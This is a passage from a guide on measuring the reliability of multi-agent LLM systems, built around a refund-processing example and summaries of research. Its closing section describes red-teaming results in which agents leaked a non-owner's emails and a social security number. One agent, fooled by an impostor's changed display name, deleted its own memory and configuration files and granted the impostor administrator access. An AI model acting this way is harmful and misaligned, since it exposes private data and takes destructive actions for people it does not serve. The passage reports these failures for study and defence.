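Suppose an agent looks up the order, then the policy, then prepares the payment. In a second run, it looks up the order twice but otherwise does the same. Turning the first list of actions into the second takes one insertion, and the longer list has four actions, so the similarity is 0.75. In a third run, the agent looks up the policy before the order. Turning the first list into this one takes two replacements out of three actions, so the similarity falls to 0.33, although both runs contain the same actions. Rabanser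 and colleagues therefore also compare how often each type of action occurs, regardless of order, and by that measure the first and third runs are identical.

For costs, they use the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If five successful runs of a claim cost 4p, 4p, 5p, 5p and 7p, the coefficient is a little over 20 percent. A shop with a fixed budget needs this figure as well as the average.

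### Testing what the agent's confidence is worth

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Suppose the record reader reports 90 percent confidence on 60 scans and reads 45 of them correctly, which is 75 percent. On another 40 scans it reports 60 percent confidence and reads 24 correctly, which is 60 percent. The gaps are 15 and 0 percentage points, and their average, weighted by the number of scans, is (60 × 15 + 40 × 0) / 100, or 9 percentage points. The calibration score is 1 minus this gap, or 0.91.

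An agent's confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still not help staff decide which cases to check. If a record-reading agent is right 80 percent of the time and reports 80 percent confidence on every scan, its confidence doesn't show which readings are more likely to be wrong. Discrimination measures how well stated confidence separates successful runs from failed ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen successful run has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failed one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

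The Brier score combines the two. It is the average squared difference between each stated confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Rabanser and colleagues subtract this average from 1. On their version, the record reader that always reports 80 percent scores 0.84. If it reported 95 percent on its correct readings and 30 percent on its wrong ones, it would score 0.98.

The most accurate agent on the Princeton dashboard gets 80.0 percent of tasks right and has a Brier score of 0.81, where higher is better. It would have scored 0.84 by reporting 80 percent confidence on every task, even though that would not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Its actual discrimination is 0.54, barely above chance. A high Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the score the agent would get by always reporting its average accuracy.

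### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on the 26 airline tasks and 165 GAIA questions. Accuracy increased steadily over those two years. The overall reliability score, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

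The overall score had less room to rise than accuracy did, because most models were already close to the maximum for robustness to tool faults and changed formats. The separate measures are more informative. Calibration clearly improved, most of all in Claude models. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Even on the airline tasks, a model's stated confidence was little help in choosing which results to accept, though it helped modestly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

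Outcome consistency improved little. On the dashboard, which averages the two benchmarks, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, or from about 0.44 to 0.84 after correcting for the five-run bias. The agents mostly chose the same types of action on each run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

Rewording the task caused trouble for some models, with robustness scores ranging from 0.76 to 0.96. Tool faults seemed to cause almost no trouble, but the test of them was mild. Each tool call had a 20 percent chance of a fault. According to the published pseudocode, the harness then retried the call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. Only about 2 percent of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in a fault the agent had to handle. The shop should include lasting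 faults, such as a delivery database that stays down for the whole run.

On the airline tasks, every model's most common rule violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Newer models broke fewer rules overall. GPT-4o identified the violations, so the counts depend on its judgement.

The results come from only two benchmarks, each run with one harness, and another harness might change them. The dashboard still listed the same 15 models in late November 2026, so it can't show whether any model released since May is more reliable. Anyone choosing a newer model would need to run the test themselves.

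### Which parts of a run vary

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) looked more closely at tool calls. Six models each repeated 19 office tasks ten times, such as finding a free hour in a calendar, which gave 1,140 traces. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same request, so all the variation came from the models. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0 and included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now old.

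The agents repeated the order of their tools more consistently than the arguments, which are the details they entered into each tool. The average similarity was 0.87 for tool order and 0.69 for arguments. Even when the agents used the same tools, their final messages matched word for word less than 5 percent of the time. A test that checks whether two replies to a customer have the same wording would fail almost every time, so the shop should compare the agents' actions instead.

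Vague requests made agents less consistent. For tasks such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", the similarity of arguments was 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clear tasks, though only four tasks were vague. Only the effect of vagueness was statistically significant, but the gap between the best model (0.81) and the worst (0.57) was slightly larger, so the figures don't fully support Yagubyan's conclusion that clearer tasks improve consistency more than a different model does. Still, rewriting an instruction is usually easier than changing models, so it makes sense to try that first.

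When agents used tools in a similar order, 90 percent of runs were correct, compared with 61 percent when the order varied more. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which marked a run as wrong if it left out a required tool. Variation in the tools' arguments had no clear link with success. Varying the wording of an email can be harmless, but varying the arguments of a payment could change the amount or the account number.

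Yagubyan also suggests checking only the first two tool calls of each run, because 60 percent of differences between runs began there. But many tasks needed only two or three calls, so most differences had to begin early. The check could miss many more differences in longer tasks.

### Disagreement between runs as a warning

Repeated runs can also help while the team is working. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, had four models answer 200 questions ten times each. Each question required facts from more than one document. Depending on the model, 82 to 87 percent of answers were correct when a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, compared with 41 to 65 percent when they followed four or more.

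Disagreement and wrong answers are linked partly because hard questions cause both. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link remained for three models but disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Disagreement was still a better warning than the agents' stated confidence. On 100 of the questions, discrimination for the three models Mehta compared was 0.65 to 0.74 using disagreement and 0.48 to 0.55 using stated confidence. Combining the two didn't help.

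The simplest way to use this is to run each question three times and accept the answer only if all three agree.

| Model | Correct, one run | Correct when three runs agree | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

If GPT-5 performed the same on refund claims as on these questions, it would decide 552 of 1,000 claims, about 66 of them wrongly, and pass 448 to staff. With one run per claim, it would get about 204 wrong. Staff would have a lot more work, and the shop would pay for three times as many runs. All three runs would also have to stop before the payment step, or a customer could get three refunds.

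A majority vote of the three runs avoids the extra work for staff, but it raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 points. Many errors begin with a wrong early step that several runs share, so the majority is often wrong too. Even the stricter rule barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, so the shop would have to test that rule on its own claims and model before relying on it.

### The same mistake five times

*Confident and Wrong* shows the limit of this warning. Mehta had four models try to fix 50 software bugs, five times each, and ran the project's tests on every fix. GPT-5 submitted a fix in all 250 runs, but only 44 percent of the fixes passed. On 19 of the 50 bugs, all five of its fixes failed. Bugs on which a model submitted five failed fixes account for 68 percent of failed runs for GPT-5, 80 percent for Llama 4, 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

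In one of these tasks, a data library silently changed the type of a table column, and the correct fix was to remove the conversion. Claude interpreted the bug report as a request for a warning that the behaviour would change. It failed all five runs, taking 30 to 50 steps to add that warning each time. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps.

Mehta concludes that the agents repeat one wrong interpretation instead of making random errors. Failed fixes for the same bug were far more alike than fixes for unrelated bugs, which isn't surprising. They were also more alike than the failed fixes for bugs on which the agent sometimes submitted nothing, which is better evidence of a repeated misinterpretation. Neither asking the agents to explain the bug before editing nor asking GPT-5 to write a failing test first changed the success rate much.

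Five matching refund decisions can therefore all be wrong, like those of the payer that always refunded the list price. Finding such an error requires checking the decisions against the known outcome.

The study also shows why one consistency score isn't enough. Claude took nearly the same number of steps each time, but its fixes for a given bug varied more than those of the other three models. It also fixed the most bugs. Across all four models, variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to variation in the fixes.

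In another test, Mehta fixed some of the bugs in advance and then gave agents the original bug reports. The agents should have changed nothing, but every model edited the working code in 60 to 90 percent of runs. The shop should run a similar test by including claims it has already refunded and counting how often the team tries to pay them again.

### A score for how far two runs will drift apart

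Edit distance counts two differently written database queries as different even if they retrieve the same data, and it can be computed only on finished runs. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues at the software company SAP address both problems with a measure they published in October 2026 in *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*.

Imagine starting two runs from the same point in a conversation. At each step, a language model compares the two actions and gives 0 if they mean the same, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relation is unclear. Later steps count for less, because the method multiplies each step's value by a discount that shrinks with every step. Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) is the expected total over all such pairs of runs:

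U(*s*) = E[*d*₀ + γ*d*₁ + γ²*d*₂ + …]

Here *s* is the starting point, *d* is the difference at each step and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. Suppose γ is 0.9 and two refund runs agree at the first step (*d* = 0), neither clearly agree nor clearly contradict each other at the second (*d* = 0.5), and contradict each other at the third (*d* = 1). Their total is 0 + 0.45 + 0.81, or 1.26.

Abichandani and colleagues train a small network to predict this score from the conversation so far, so the harness can get a score at each turn without starting a second run. They prove that if the true score is 0.1, two runs contradict each other at the next step at most 10 percent of the time, and at least 80 percent of the agent's choices fall into one group of equivalent actions. For the proof, they assume that the model comparing the actions judges their meaning correctly.

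They also trained small Qwen models with a reward for lowering the RSD score. On a benchmark of tool use, this reduced the coefficient of variation of the agents' progress by 50.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 26.8 percent for one with 7 billion. On τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, the coefficient fell by 30.9 percent for the smaller model but rose by 14.2 percent for the larger one. The larger model's RSD score on τ²-bench didn't improve either (0.873 before training, 0.875 after).

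They trace the rise to one task on which the trained model failed more often. The standard deviation of its progress fell from 0.518 to 0.354, but its average progress fell even further, from 0.375 to 0.125, so the ratio of standard deviation to average rose. The model became steadier mainly by failing more, and RSD doesn't distinguish consistent failure from consistent success.

Each test used only eight tasks with eight runs each. Some reported figures are also inconsistent. For one untrained model, pass^3 is 20.0 percent, but the single-run success rate is 14.1 percent. On the same tasks, three successes in a row can't be more likely than one success, so the two figures probably come from different sets of tasks. For now, RSD is a promising research measure, and the shop can learn more from comparing decisions and payments directly.

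### How many runs are enough

The number of runs needed depends on the purpose of the test. Comparing models takes more than one run per task. Mehta repeatedly drew one run per question from 8,000 runs of four models, and in 29.3 percent of draws the models ranked in a different order than they did over all the runs. Measuring consistency on a single task takes even more runs. Yagubyan found that results from ten runs were only moderately stable and recommends at least 30.

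For an average over many claims, testing more claims usually helps more than running each one more times. With five runs of each of 26 claims, the typical error in A's success rate is 3.5 percentage points, because all 130 runs provide new information. For B it is 7.8 points, because four of the five runs of each claim add nothing new. More runs per claim would reduce A's error but not B's, while more claims would reduce both. Five runs of each of 300 claims is a reasonable start for the refund team. At 19p a run, the cost of a team in the earlier example, those 1,500 runs would cost £285. Runs with changed wording or tool faults would add to that.

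Measuring rare failures takes far more runs. Suppose the payer handles 300 different claims without sending money to a wrong account. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, it would still have a 5 percent chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰), so the shop can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 1 percent. At 1,000 claims a day, that allows up to ten wrong payments a day. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or £5,700 at 19p each, and a rate that low still allows up to one wrong payment every ten days. Thirty runs of the same ten claims can't replace 300 different claims, since the dangerous claim may not be among the ten. The cost of showing that a disaster is very rare is another reason to have a program enforce rule 2 on account numbers.

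These figures apply only to the team that was tested. Pan and colleagues point out that the evidence may no longer hold once the model, a prompt or a tool changes, and that the affected parts then need new tests. The shop can reuse its claims and measures to check the running team later.

### Will better models make these measures unnecessary?

An agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully report 100 percent confidence every time. Some people therefore expect capable agents to be reliable, and for outcome consistency this is partly true. An agent with an average success rate *p* has a true outcome consistency of at least (2*p* − 1)², so at 99 percent success the score is at least 0.96, even if the failures are completely random.

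A refund team with 99 percent success still gets ten claims a day wrong, and staff need to be able to find them. If the team reports 99 percent confidence on every claim, it is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.99, but staff can't use its confidence to find the ten errors because it is the same for every claim. Rabanser and colleagues expect harder benchmarks to keep models well short of perfect accuracy, and people tend to give better agents harder work. The paper's results so far support measuring reliability separately from accuracy, because newer models gained more in accuracy than in reliability. Individual failures will matter more as models improve and overall scores become less informative.

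### When different paths are harmless

Rabanser and colleagues accept that more consistency isn't always better. A brainstorming tool should give different ideas each time, and an agent that can try another route may cope better when a database is down. They suggest leaving the path measures out of the overall score where variety is useful. Claude's success with varied bug fixes supports this, as does Yagubyan's finding that different arguments often lead to the same result.

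In refund work, order matters for only some steps. The record reader can look up the payment or the delivery first, but it matters a great deal that the payer waits for the reviewer's approval before sending money, even if the customer would get the right amount either way. An edit distance gives both swaps the same weight, so the shop should use path similarity to find runs worth reading, and have a program check the few steps whose order the specification fixes.

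## Testing whether differences between agents shrink or grow

How often agents correct each other's mistakes can matter as much as how often they make them, but a success rate for the whole team doesn't show what happens to a mistake as it passes from one agent to another. For example, if the record reader gives the dispatch date as the delivery date, the policy checker may catch the error, or it may base a refusal on the wrong date.

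### Errors in a chain

Suppose five agents work one after another and each is right 90 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and nobody repairs any, 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, of the results are right. If a check after each agent catches and repairs 80 percent of errors, each step goes wrong only 2 percent of the time, and 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent, of the results are right. A check that tends to miss the same errors the agents make might catch only 30 percent. Each step would then go wrong 7 percent of the time, and 0.93⁵, or about 70 percent, of the results would be right.

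This calculation assumes that any unrepaired error makes the result wrong and that a check never damages correct work. The first assumption is often too pessimistic. For example, a wrong delivery date does no harm if both it and the correct date fall within the 30 days the policy allows. Checks can also damage correct work. If the better check does this to 2 percent of the correct work it is given, the share of correct results falls from 90 to 82 percent.

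Low catch rates are realistic. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model, each in a fresh session, together found 42.7 percent of the errors. One review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7 percent. At those catch rates, the chain of five agents would get about 74 and 80 percent of results right, respectively.

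The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than a different model, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. A cheaper outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model. The records of the same-model reviews also lack the raw output, so the comparison needs repeating.

### Why voting helps only when agents make different mistakes

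Instead of checking one policy checker's decision, the shop could ask three checkers and take the majority decision. If each is right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97 percent of the time. If all three always fail on the same claims, the shop pays three times as much and the majority is still right only 90 percent of the time.

Voting loses most of its benefit even when the checkers share only some of their errors. Suppose all three checkers get the same 8 claims in 100 wrong, and each also gets 2 others wrong at random. Voting then raises accuracy only from 90 to about 92 percent. This is worse when the only choices are "grant" and "refuse", because any two checkers that are wrong must give the same answer.

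Models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested voting among 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions, though teams aren't its main subject. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, probably in part because weaker models had equal votes. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting gave no way to tell which model that was.

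Models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. That pair is extreme, but the study also found that more accurate models tend to share more errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation for human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3, although those figures come from other research on other questions.

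The shop can measure the overlap on its own claims. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and counts how often both give the same wrong answer. If at least one of the policy checker and the reviewer is wrong on 40 old claims, and both make the same mistake on 24 of them, the overlap is 60 percent. With that much overlap, the reviewer adds much less protection than its own success rate suggests.

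### When agents follow the majority

Two agents can make the same mistake without exchanging a message. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish this from conformity, in which one agent adopts another's error. Using different models may help with shared blind spots, but conformity depends on what the agents can see of each other's answers.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open models a question along with the same wrong answer from seven other participants. The models switched from their own answer to the wrong one 13.3 percent of the time. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 6.7 percent.

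Even arbitrary group labels changed the model's conformity. When the system prompt put the model in "Group Blue" and the seven others in "Group Green", conformity fell to 4.2 percent. Across the three types of label Soffer and colleagues tried, conformity rose to 16.7 percent when the majority belonged to the model's own group. Adding one participant with the right answer, which greatly reduces conformity in people, made no difference if that participant belonged to the majority's group. If it belonged to the other group, conformity rose to 21.4 percent. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects.

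Conformity can also make agents surer of a mistake. In an example from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), seven agents judged a claim about spiders and split four to three, with confidence between 55 and 63 percent. After three rounds of reading each other's explanations, they agreed on the wrong answer. One agent that changed sides went from 63 to 80 percent confidence.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that groups gained when an agent switched to a better majority answer, but a single switch to a worse one could cancel the gain. If the shop does use a vote, it should collect all three decisions before any checker sees another's. That prevents copying, although the checkers may still miss the same problems.

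### Committees that drift apart

*Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) studies whether the same discussion, started twice from almost the same point, ends with the same result. This is a separate problem from whether agents reach the right answer, which is the concern with voting and conformity. In the study, committees of five agents discussed a policy question for 20 rounds. There were 12 questions, on subjects such as health and immigration, each with three options. In every round, each agent read up to 15 earlier arguments, wrote a new one and divided its preference among the options.

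To see whether runs drift apart, the researchers average the five agents' preferences after each round and measure how far apart the averages are in different runs. If one committee puts 50, 30 and 20 percent on the three options and another puts 40, 40 and 20 percent, the distance between them is √(0.1² + 0.1²), or 0.14. The divergence D(*t*) is the average distance over all pairs of runs after round *t*:

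D(*t*) = 2 / (*R*(*R* − 1)) × Σ ‖p̄ᵢ(*t*) − p̄ⱼ(*t*)‖

Here *R* is the number of runs, p̄ᵢ(*t*) is the average preference in run *i*, and the sum covers each pair of runs once. The index λ is the slope of the logarithm of D(*t*) from round 3 to round 20. A positive λ means that the runs move apart, with D(*t*) growing by a roughly constant percentage each round, and a negative λ means that they come together.

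In one experiment, Shimao and colleagues removed rerun noise by running the committee on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with greedy decoding on a single GPU, which made repeated runs identical. They then changed only the wording or layout of the question, using 20 versions that they checked by hand to make sure the facts and options stayed the same. The committees still drifted apart on nearly all 12 questions and often recommended different options. When the agents judged without discussion, the recommendation often depended less on the wording. Discussion therefore seems to enlarge differences caused by the wording, though not on every question.

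Another experiment kept the wording fixed and measured how much reruns differed on commercial models at temperature zero. The table gives the results for one health question. The last column converts λ into the growth in distance between rounds 3 and 20.

| Committee | λ | Growth in distance |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, with roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
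| Mixed models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Mixed models, with roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

Giving the agents roles, such as chair or advocate for welfare, made runs diverge faster when all the agents used the same model, but more slowly when the committee mixed models. More variety doesn't always mean less stability. Removing the chair's role, which was to pull the arguments together, reduced the divergence most on this question. Cutting the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3 reduced it on all four questions where the researchers tried it.

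The wording experiment is better evidence of amplification than the experiment with commercial models, where every round adds new noise that could push runs apart by itself. A growth rate doesn't show how large the gap is. A distance that grows fivefold from 0.01 to 0.05 may not change any recommendation. Because these policy questions have no agreed right answer, the study can't show whether the less stable committees made worse decisions.

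### Near-ties as turning points

A near-tie between tokens is a likely place for a discussion to change direction. In *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026) looked for such places in a five-agent committee that discussed how to pay for health care, again on Qwen2.5-7B with greedy decoding. For each token, they recorded the margin, which is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores.

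They first confirmed that they could replay a message exactly. Then they replayed it, slightly changing only the internal numbers from which the model computes the scores for one token, and checked whether any of the next ten tokens differed. The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8 percent) at tokens with a small margin, and in none of 2,560 trials at tokens with a large margin.

Some of the pushes were very strong, but the contrast remained without the two largest sizes (142 of 3,840 trials against none of 1,920). Direction also mattered in a separate test on near-ties, where pushes that narrowed the margin changed the text 43 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for pushes that widened it.

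Shimao and Khern-am-nuai let the committee continue from 15 of the changed messages. The later text differed in all 15, but only four led to a change in the agents' preferences or decision, and three ended in a different final decision. The researchers selected these 15 cases, so three in 15 isn't an estimate of how often a changed word alters a decision. The cases do show that changing one token can change the final decision, and that the later agents often reach the same decision anyway.

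The study didn't include a single agent for comparison, so it can't show that a committee makes these changes larger. A single model's outputs also diverge after one changed token, as in Gond and colleagues' tests, and *Chaos in reason* (2026) found the same in step-by-step reasoning.

If the shop runs an open model, it can use small margins as a warning. A near-tie between "grant" and "refuse" is a good reason to send the claim to the refunds manager, but most near-ties, such as one between "parcel" and "package", are harmless.

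### Interaction that steadies agents

Other experiments found that agents become steadier when they interact. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten-round games. In each round, both agents chose A or B, and the two choices together decided the points. In half of the games, the agents sent each other a one-sentence message before choosing. Economists call this cheap talk because sending a message doesn't reduce an agent's points or commit it to a choice.

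The experiment covered four small open models, four games and six descriptions of the situation, with 100 pairs for each combination, both with and without messages. Agents changed their choice from one round to the next 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them. Choices were steadier with messages in 71 of the 96 combinations, less steady in five and not clearly different in the rest. In all five combinations where choices were less steady, the prompt described a social or team situation.

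Most of the drop in switching comes from Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, which changed their choice more than 90 percent of the time without messages, mostly by alternating between A and B. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma 2 and 8.3 for Falcon 3.

Lorè and colleagues show that messages make an agent's choices steadier within a run, but not that two runs become more alike. An agent that plays A, B, A, B in every game keeps switching within each run, even though all its runs are identical. The results therefore don't contradict the committee experiments, which measure something else.

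Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, offer a reason why a discussion might settle. Three agents sat in a ring, and each could see only one neighbour's previous answer. They had to name a disease from a list of symptoms and revised their answers over five rounds. The researchers ran ten cases three times on each of three open models and fitted this equation to the agents' stated probabilities:

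new opinion = old opinion − α × (old opinion − neighbour's opinion) − β × (old opinion − anchor)

The anchor is a fixed opinion that the agent keeps moving back towards, whatever its neighbour writes. Suppose an agent gives a disease a probability of 60 percent, its neighbour gives 50 percent, and the agent's anchor is 90 percent. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.34, the neighbour's opinion lowers the agent's answer by 2 points and the anchor raises it by about 10, so its next answer is about 68 percent. The agent becomes more confident after reading a less confident opinion, which simple averaging can't explain.

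If the equation holds and the anchors don't change, differences between runs must shrink. If every agent starts 10 points higher in one run than in another, the runs would be 6.6 points apart after one round and about 1.3 points apart after five (0.66⁵ is 0.125). These figures are calculated from the equation, as Pokharel and Dantu did not measure the distance between runs directly.

The equation also predicted new runs well for only one of the three models. For Llama-3.1-70B, it explained 44 percent of the variation in how opinions moved, compared with about 5 percent for simpler averaging rules. For Qwen3-32B it did no better than those rules, and for gpt-oss-20b it did much worse. Committees can also settle on a wrong diagnosis. Llama's committees reached the correct one in 43 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for the other two models.

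### What might decide between the two

No experiment has varied everything likely to make differences between agents shrink or grow. Kim and colleagues' amplification factors estimate extra coordination work, so they don't help here. The studies suggest a few things to look at, starting with how often agents read and react to each other's output.

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) expresses this as a mathematical condition. In its model, a matrix describes how strongly each agent's errors affect every other agent in the next round. The matrix's largest eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which errors multiply each round, so errors die out if it is below 1 and spread if it is above 1. Over five rounds, ten errors would shrink to about three with an eigenvalue of 0.8 and grow to about 25 with an eigenvalue of 1.2. The condition is theoretical, but it fits the finding that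 committees with shorter memories diverged more slowly.

It also suggests that the refund team is at less risk than a committee. Its messages mostly travel one way, so an error passes each agent once instead of circulating. The only loop begins when the reviewer sends a step back, and rule 8 ends it after two rejections.

A fixed anchor outside the conversation should also help. In the diagnosis experiment, the anchor came from the model and could be wrong. The refund team has a better one in the order database, because a reviewer that opens the payment record gets the same account number however the earlier agents worded their messages.

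Whether agents express disagreement matters as well. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a team that starts with a wrong majority. The withholding rate *c* is how often an agent that disagrees with the majority states the majority's answer anyway. The rate *a* is how often such an agent also gives the majority's answer when the researchers ask it privately. The net correction rate γ is how much more often agents move to the right answer than away from it after seeing disagreement. A correct minority can grow only if *c* is below a critical rate:

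*c*\* = γ / (γ + *a*)

If γ is 0.3 and *a* is 0.5, the critical withholding rate is 37.5 percent. The correct minority grows by 14 percent a round when the withholding rate is 20 percent, and shrinks by 18 percent a round when it is 60 percent. Because the minority is correct, the shop would want the difference between agents to grow until the minority has persuaded the rest.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models. On three of four sets of tasks, discussion helped less the further a team's withholding rate was above its critical rate. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value cohesion increased it. When the researchers forced agents to state the majority's answer every time, the benefit of discussion almost disappeared. Forbidding withholding helped only one of the four models tested, since the others already gave the same answers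 in public and in private.

Turning off step-by-step reasoning made discussion more useful in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments, although reasoning made agents less conformist in Soffer and colleagues' tests. The results may differ because Soffer and colleagues gave each model the whole question, while Mansuri and colleagues divided the clues among the agents. With the clues divided, the reasoning models mainly shared those that supported their own answer. A shop therefore can't assume that a model that reasons better will also work better in a team.

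### A perturbation test for the refund team

The shop can test whether differences between its own agents shrink or grow by changing one agent's message, holding the rest fixed and comparing the final decisions. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, ran a similar test on Werewolf, a seven-player game in which the group tries to identify two secret werewolves. They saved the state of 30 games at the start of each day and replayed the day with one player's messages reworded to be simpler, more elaborate or more polite. As a control, they also replayed each day without rewording.

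In the controls, where nothing was changed, 14.2 percent of the other players' votes still differed from the original game. With simpler wording, about 16 percent differed. Without the controls, all of those differences would have looked like an effect of the wording. After allowing for the number of comparisons, Li and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on votes, night-time actions or trust in the speaker. Small changes in wording therefore don't always grow. But each replay covered one day of a game instead of 20 rounds of discussion, and variation between replays could have hidden a small effect.

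For the refund team, a good message to start with is the record reader's message giving the policy checker the delivery date. The shop picks 300 old claims made within 30 days of delivery but more than 30 days after dispatch, so that confusing the two dates would change the decision. It uses a frozen database and a dummy payment tool, and saves each run just before the policy checker reads the message.

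*The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that the saved state must include memory contents and decisions about which agent acts next, as well as the replies and tool results in an ordinary recording. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) adds that testers should measure how faithfully a saved run restores instead of assuming that it restores faithfully. The shop can restore 50 runs and check whether the policy checker's context matches the original character for character in each.

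From each saved point, the harness continues the run three times:

- with the original message, as a control;
- with the same facts in different words;
- with the dispatch date in place of the delivery date.

The models, the prompts, the database and everything before the message stay fixed. The later agents run live because the shop wants to measure their reactions. The control has to go through the same save-and-restore process as the changed versions, as in *ReplayRCA* (2026), where the original action serves as a placebo. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) also suggests making the change, undoing it and confirming that the message is back to its original state, to guard against faults that the editing itself introduces.

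The results might look like these invented ones:

| Record reader's message | Final decision differs from the original run | Difference from control |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 300 (4%) | |
| Same facts, different words | 15 of 300 (5%) | 1 point |
| Dispatch date as delivery date | 60 of 300 (20%) | 16 points |

The effect of the wording is too small to distinguish from chance. The wrong date clearly changes decisions, but the team still reached its original decision in 240 of the 300 claims, so it repaired about 80 percent of these errors. This gives the shop a catch rate for the chain calculation, measured on its own agents. At 19p for a full run, 300 original runs and 900 replays cost at most £228.

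The shop should also compare the runs after each agent, because the final decisions alone can hide where a difference grows. Suppose the wrong date changes the policy checker's decision on 70 percent of claims but the final decision on only 20 percent. The reviewer is then correcting most of the changed decisions, and a weaker reviewer would let many more errors through. The shop can repeat the test on the policy checker's message to the payer, and on claims that the reviewer sends back, where a small difference has another chance to grow.

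A team could pass all of this by ignoring the record reader. The shop therefore also needs some claims in which it changes both the facts and the message, for example by moving the delivery date to 40 days ago in the database and the message. The decision on these claims should change from a refund to a refusal.

If harmless rewording changes decisions, the shop should replace free text with fixed fields and repeat the test. If wrong dates get through, it should have a program compare the date in the message with the one in the database.

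## Deciding which agents and messages to trust

A program can catch a wrong delivery date by comparing it with the database, but the refund team's agents also get messages that ask them to act. Suppose the payer reads, "Reviewer: claim 4107 approved, refund £40 to the card that paid." Before the payer acts, the shop has to know who sent the message, whether the sender may ask for this payment, and whether the content is true. A message can pass one of these tests and fail another. The record reader might write under its own name but have no right to approve a payment. The reviewer has that right but may have the amount wrong, and a stranger may truthfully report that a toaster arrived cracked.

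A digital signature proves who signed a message, but not that the message is true. The sender computes the signature from the text with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that text. If the record reader misreads the dispatch date and signs "delivered 12 days ago", the signature is still valid even though the date is wrong.

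### Orders from the wrong person

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, chat channels, lasting memory and control of a computer. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers tried to make them misbehave. Four agents ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, but the agents did most of what anyone asked as long as the request looked harmless. One gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who wasn't its owner, and most of the emails had nothing to do with that researcher. Another refused to reveal a social security number from an email, then forwarded the whole email with the number in it.

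In another test, a researcher changed their display name to the owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID didn't match the owner's. In a new private channel, the agent didn't check the ID. It accepted the impostor, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and gave the impostor administrator access.

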